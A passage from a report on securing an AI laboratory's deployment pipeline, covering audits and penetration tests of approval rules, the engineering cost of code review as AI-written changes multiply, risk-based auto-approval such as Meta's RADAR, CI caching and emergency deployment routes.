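Suppose the laboratory merges 10,000 changes in a year, and the auditor picks 60 at random and finds that all of them had proper approval. If 5% of all merges had bypassed the rule, the chance of this result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so widespread evasion is unlikely. But if an attacker had bypassed the rule once, the chance of finding that merge would be only 60 in 10,000, or 0.6%.

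One hostile merge can compromise the cluster, so the auditor should compare every commit on the deployment branch with the record of approvals. A short program can check a whole year of commits. The comparison is only as reliable as the records, which must be kept where the laboratory's GitHub owners cannot change them.

To test the record of overrides, the auditor can ask an owner to suspend the rule at a time the security team does not expect. The suspension should appear in the separate log and trigger an alert that someone responds to. A response the next morning would be too late to stop an attack, although the log would still help investigators. Without such a test, an empty log could mean either that nobody overrode the rule or that the system failed to record the overrides.

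A test attack gives more direct evidence. For SL3, RAND recommends giving an expert outside team substantial funding, the system's design and code, and an employee's credentials. A system at that level should have two independent layers of defence, and the testers attack each as if the other had already failed. If the testers break through either layer, the system fails the test.

For the example laboratory, the testers could try to install a harmless program on the training cluster using one engineer's token. They could then repeat the attempt with an owner's token, and finally with two engineers' tokens. A laboratory that relies only on GitHub's settings would probably pass the first test and fail the other two. If the cluster also requires two hardware keys, the laboratory should pass all three. A failed attack shows only that the testers did not find a way in during the time they had,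 so the result means little unless the auditor also reports what access they had and how long they spent.

Outsiders rarely see evidence of this kind. OpenAI mentioned a penetration test in its 2024 description but gave no results. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but that review does not assess "substantive outcomes". The policy requires a fuller outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the policy, can also request an outside review, which may be private. In either case, the reviewers comment on the company's reasoning and evidence, and the policy does not require them to attack its systems.

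Developers have good reason not to publish details of their weaknesses, but they could publish other information without helping attackers much. They could disclose a test's date and scope, the credentials the testers received, whether the testers reached the weights or the training cluster, and whether a second test confirmed the repairs. They could also publish the number of overrides each quarter and the share that a second person reviewed afterwards.

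Pipelines change too often for an annual test to stay valid for long. At SL4, RAND recommends software that continually tries to send data out of the protected environment and raises an alarm if it succeeds. To test its pipeline the same way, the laboratory could have a test account push a branch each night with a workflow that requests the deployment credential. The request should always fail. If it succeeds, the laboratory will know within a day that someone has weakened a setting, and can pause deployments until it finds out who and why.

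## What the controls cost in engineering speed

Standards and laws leave most pipeline controls to the developer, so cost often decides whether a laboratory adopts a control and keeps it switched on. Authors wait for approval, and reviewers spend time reading. Jobs run more slowly or need more machines, and somebody has to build and maintain the controls. The example laboratory could estimate all four costs, here with invented figures:

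| Cost | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approval | 120 merges a week, each held up for half a working day | About 12 changes waiting at any moment |
| Reviewers' time | 15 minutes of review for each of the 120 merges | 30 hours a week |
| Slower or dearer jobs | 500 GPU jobs a day, each losing 13 minutes to start-up and an empty cache | About 108 machine-hours a day |
| Building and maintaining the controls | One engineer working on them half-time | 20 hours a week |

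The 30 hours of review come to an hour and a half for each of the 20 engineers, and requiring a second approver would double that. If the laboratory made its GPU workers single-use, it would lose the 108 machine-hours, equivalent to four and a half GPU machines running around the clock without doing useful work. That is a good reason to keep the workers persistent for tests that carry no valuable credentials.

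Time spent waiting for review needs a different remedy from time spent reviewing. A change that takes 15 minutes to read may sit in a queue for a day, and faster reviewers won't shorten that delay if nobody checks the queue. The author can usually start something else, but has to return to the old problem when comments arrive. The longer a change stays open, the more likely a colleague is to have edited the same code.

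### How long reviews take

Figures from before the surge in AI-written code suggest that peer review can be quick. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) cites a 2018 study of Google, where the median change was accepted less than four hours after submission and the median developer did four reviews a week. A 2022 study of eight large open-source projects found a median of under 24 hours.

In a more recent survey, *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), 100 respondents estimated their own review time. The median was about three hours a week, and a few reported as many as 16. In the same survey, 47% expected to be spending more time on review in five years, and 23% expected to be spending less. The laboratory's hour and a half per engineer is about half the median, and a second approver would bring it to about three hours.

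Research teams seem to wait longer for code review than Google's developers did. *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) surveyed engineers who write scientific research software and found that most received a first response within a week, but many waited four to seven days. An AI laboratory that deploys several times a day could not work at that pace.

### DORA's finding about outside approval

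Engineers who object to approval rules often cite DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), Google's long-running research programme that surveys software teams. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) compared organisations on how quickly and reliably they delivered software. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if significant changes needed formal approval from an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager. DORA found no evidence that this approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

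DORA's proposed explanation is that slow approval encourages teams to release changes in large batches, which fail more often. Its data supported this. Respondents who understood how a change got from submission to acceptance were also 1.8 times more likely to be among the elite performers.

These are survey correlations, and the causation could run the other way. DORA observes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals, so some of the low performers may have had boards because they were already struggling. *Accelerate*, as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, calls outside approval worse than no approval process. The survey cannot support that conclusion for security, because it measured how often releases broke and how quickly teams repaired them, and those figures would not show whether a board had prevented an occasional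 theft.

The finding also concerns people outside the team. DORA recommends review by a colleague instead, and its *Streamlining change approval* says this can meet the common regulatory requirement that no one person controls a change from end to end. The example laboratory has a rule of this kind. The speed of peer review still matters. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2023* (2023) associates faster code reviews with 50% higher delivery performance, although part of that link follows from the way performance is measured, since time spent in review counts towards the time a change takes to reach users.

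### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, July 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

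| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines in a pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times the baseline, but AI did not necessarily cause all of the increase. The main estimate, a gain of 1.46 times at the April 2026 level of use, comes from comparing each developer's output before and after adopting the tools with that of colleagues in the same months. Even this figure is uncertain, since developers chose when to adopt the tools, and other statistical methods gave smaller effects. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit because it had many new code repositories.

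Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review, because the company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge, after adjustment for author, month and size. They received more comments but no extra rounds of revision.

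The company coped mainly by sending fewer changes to human reviewers. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged changes with a written human comment took about 63 hours or more from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The same threshold for all merged changes peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because more changes bypassed written review.

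If the example laboratory's 20 engineers each produced 44.3 pull requests a month, together they would produce about 204 a week. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 51 hours a week. Longer changes would take longer to review, unless reviewers read them less carefully.

Other data also show output growing faster than delivery. *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* (Powell and Schmitt, 2026) reports on CircleCI's analysis of more than 28 million pipeline runs on its service. Average throughput rose 59%, with almost all of the increase coming from the top teams, and fewer teams could turn their extra activity into software that reached customers. CircleCI sells pipeline services, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) describes a similar pattern in DORA's research, where AI improved throughput, often at the expense of stability.

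### Approval when reviewers cannot keep up

The company saw no jump in failures. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is mildly reassuring about the risk of accidents, but these measures don't capture slow damage to the code.

The revert rate is almost no use as a measure of security, because teams revert a change when they notice that it has broken something, and a competent attacker writes code that works. A two-person rule protects the cluster only if the second person might refuse, and a heavy volume of reviews makes refusal less likely. At the company, approvals without a written comment held steady at about half of all pull requests while commented reviews became rarer. Reviewers who approved without commenting may have read every line or none,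 and the record doesn't show which.

The laboratory calculated earlier that requiring two accounts for a change would leave an annual risk of 6.0%, or 8.7% if a colleague approves a thief's change unread one time in ten. If hurried colleagues did so one time in three, the risk would be about 15%. If the change can take an automated route that no person sees, a thief needs only one stolen account and the risk returns to 33.2%.

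The number of pull requests that people can read properly is a security limit. When AI writes more than that, the laboratory can slow the authors, add reviewers or decide openly which changes will go without human approval. He and colleagues recommend deciding this in advance and monitoring which code people no longer review. If nobody decides, reviewers under pressure will approve changes they haven't read.

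### Sorting changes by risk

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system Meta uses to approve some changes without human review. Over a year, the number of changes per developer rose 51% and the number of significant lines in the average change rose 106%, which together imply about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

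RADAR excludes certain changes, such as those to open-source code or to systems covered by American financial-reporting rules. A model trained on past changes then predicts how likely each remaining change is to cause trouble in production. Among changes written by people, only the 5% with the lowest predicted risk qualify by default. A language model must also read the code and classify everything in it, with high confidence, as belonging to a safe category, such as deleting unused code. Some qualifying changes can go live before a person reviews them, while those that meet stricter tests need no human review.

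Meta applies looser thresholds to changes written by AI agents but adds other controls. Each standard set of instructions for an agent needs a 60-day record without a production incident. Meta also caps how many changes from each set can go live in a day, and delays each change to give a person time to object.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them live. Those changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of others, and developers reverted them a third as often. But RADAR selects the safest changes, which would have caused fewer incidents under any form of review. Adams and colleagues, who all work at Meta, also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%". A time cannot fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that other changes took several times as long. The median time spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%,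 which is easier to interpret.

A risk model that works for accidents may fail against an attacker because it was trained on honest mistakes. Someone who knows roughly which changes it rates as safe can disguise hostile code as a small tidy-up. A thief using an experienced engineer's account also gets that engineer's eligibility to skip review. The example laboratory could use a risk score to send more changes to human reviewers, since a wrong score would then only cause delay. It should not let a low score waive approval for code that the cluster will run.

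Fixed rules are harder to manipulate. DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake because it spreads attention too thinly. The laboratory could require one approver for every merge and a second only for changes to workflow files, cloud permissions and deployment settings. If 18 of the 120 weekly merges include such changes, and each second approval takes 15 minutes, second approvals would take four and a half hours a week, compared with 30 hours if every merge needed one.

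The narrower rule saves reading time and stops an attacker with two accounts from removing the pipeline's protections. But the attacker could still hide something in ordinary training code, which also runs on the cluster, so the annual risk of hostile code reaching the cluster stays at 6.0%. Requiring a second approver for every change would lower that risk to 0.7%, although owner overrides and shared thefts would reduce the benefit. It would also add about 25 hours of reading each week. Whether the extra reading is justified depends on what the cluster can reach, and it probably is if the cluster holds finished weights.

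### Smaller changes and distant reviewers

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises research in which large changes delayed approval, overloaded reviewers, led to less useful comments and reduced the number of defects caught. Limiting the size of changes therefore helps both speed and security. At the company He and colleagues studied, however, AI tools increased the median size of changes.

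Splitting a change has drawbacks too. If every change became two and each half ran the full set of GPU tests, the laboratory could lose up to another 108 machine-hours a day to start-up and empty caches. It can avoid most of this by running GPU tests only when a change affects code that uses a GPU, though it may miss a change that affects that code in an unexpected way. An attacker can also spread a hostile change across several harmless-looking pieces, so reviewers need to see how a series of small changes fits together.

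Reviewers in other time zones reduce waiting without reducing scrutiny. An engineer who finishes at 5 p.m. would wait 16 hours for colleagues in the same office, but someone eight time zones to the west is just starting work. With only 20 engineers, though, few distant colleagues will know a given part of the code. They may also be less likely to notice that a request is out of character or that its supposed author should be asleep. For changes to code that handles weights, the laboratory might prefer the overnight wait, which gives the account holder time to object if someone else submitted the change.

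### Start-up time and caches

A clean worker takes longer because it starts from scratch. The 13 minutes in the example might include five to start the machine and eight to download packages and compile code that a persistent worker would already have.

The laboratory can shorten the wait by starting single-use workers before anyone needs them. If 500 jobs a day arrived at an even rate, fewer than two machines would be starting up at any moment. If half the jobs arrived within four hours, an average of about five machines would be starting up during that period. Engineers would no longer notice the five-minute startup, but each machine would still need that time, and a few GPUs would sit idle in case a job arrived.

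Reducing the machine-hours requires shortening the preparation itself, usually by putting common packages into the image from which workers start. The image then needs rebuilding whenever those packages change, and it may lack security fixes between rebuilds. The pipeline that builds the image needs as much protection as the deployment pipeline.

Caches can recover some of the remaining eight minutes, but they save less than many teams expect. *The Promise and Reality of Continuous Integration Caching* (Ghaleb, da Costa and Zou, 2026) examined 513,384 builds from 1,279 open-source projects on Travis CI, an older pipeline service. Only 30% of the projects used caching, and about a third of those saw substantially shorter builds. In 27%, the cache contained outdated files. The builds date from 2016 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date, but the study gives a good reason to measure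 a cache's benefit before accepting its risks.

In that study, projects uploaded files to the cache in 97% of builds, and uploads took six times as long as downloads. If a download takes one minute and an upload six, a job with read-only access spends one minute on the cache instead of seven. Denying test jobs write access therefore removes a way to poison later jobs and can also make the tests faster.

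A trusted job still has to fill the cache. *How Developers Adopt, Use, and Evolve CI/CD Caching* (2026) illustrates a common method of naming each cache after the worker's operating system and a checksum of the files that list the project's packages. When the list changes, the name changes and the old cache no longer matches. An engineer who adds a package would wait for a full download on every test until a colleague approved the merge and the trusted job saved a new copy. The deployment job should still build without a cache, although this is slower.

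### Building the controls and keeping them on

After its March compromise, LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline by isolating the stages and adding an internal staging branch, according to Dholakia and Jaffer's *April Townhall Updates*. Proposed changes now had to pass tests before entering that branch, and only that branch could be merged into the main one. As a side effect, the team had to publish release notes manually instead of automatically while it looked for a better method. Each stable release was also supposed to spend seven days in production testing, which can catch faults but delays every improvement.

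All of these controls need ongoing work. Someone has to update pinned versions, approve packages for the internal store, rebuild worker images and investigate jobs that a new network rule has broken. The laboratory's 20 hours a week could easily be too low in the first months. If nobody has time for this work, engineers will request exceptions, and the exceptions will tend to outlast the problems that caused them.

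A team can relax even a strong control to meet a fairly ordinary need. IT-Administrator reports that LiteLLM relaxed its release rule days before the October attack so that two engineers could deliver bug fixes for older versions every day. A second approved device might have met that need without weakening the rule.

OpenAI made the largest public claim about cost in August 2026, when it said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Those standards cover far more than pipelines, and OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, so nobody can tell from the statement how much a merge rule or a single-use worker slows engineering.

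OpenAI estimated that monitoring requires compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights), with wide variation between workloads. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the same figure more loosely, as an additional burden on aspects of training. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That excludes engineers' time and delayed research, so the total could be much higher.

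OpenAI reduced part of the harm by giving priority to safety and alignment research when it restored work. A smaller laboratory can similarly introduce single-use workers in stages. If it starts with the deployment job, it gets most of the protection before paying for the expensive GPU tests.

### An emergency route

The laboratory will eventually need to fix something faster than its normal process allows. DORA advises making the normal process quick and reliable enough for emergencies. If a tested change can reach the cluster in 40 minutes with one colleague's approval, few outages will justify skipping that approval. Engineers will treat many more problems as emergencies if the process takes two days.

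The laboratory still needs an emergency route for deploying changes when the approval service is down or the usual reviewers are unreachable. That route can skip the slower tests and the wait for the file's usual owner. It should still require two people with hardware keys and record exactly what they installed, because an attacker can invent an emergency or cause a real one. Emergency access should expire within an hour or two, and the system should alert someone who did not request the access.

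A colleague who took no part in the change should review it by the next working day. If nobody does, the system can automatically restore the last approved version, unless that would bring back the fault. Reviewing a change after it is deployed can come too late to prevent theft, because code that runs for one night can copy credentials or weights before anyone reads it. Reversing the change doesn't delete the stolen copies, so the reviewer also has to check what the code accessed and replace any secret it could have read.

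The laboratory should count how often people use the emergency route. Twice a year is plausible for a team of 20. If people use it every week, the laboratory should find out which step they are avoiding and make that step faster, because an attacker can hide much more easily among weekly emergencies than among rare ones.
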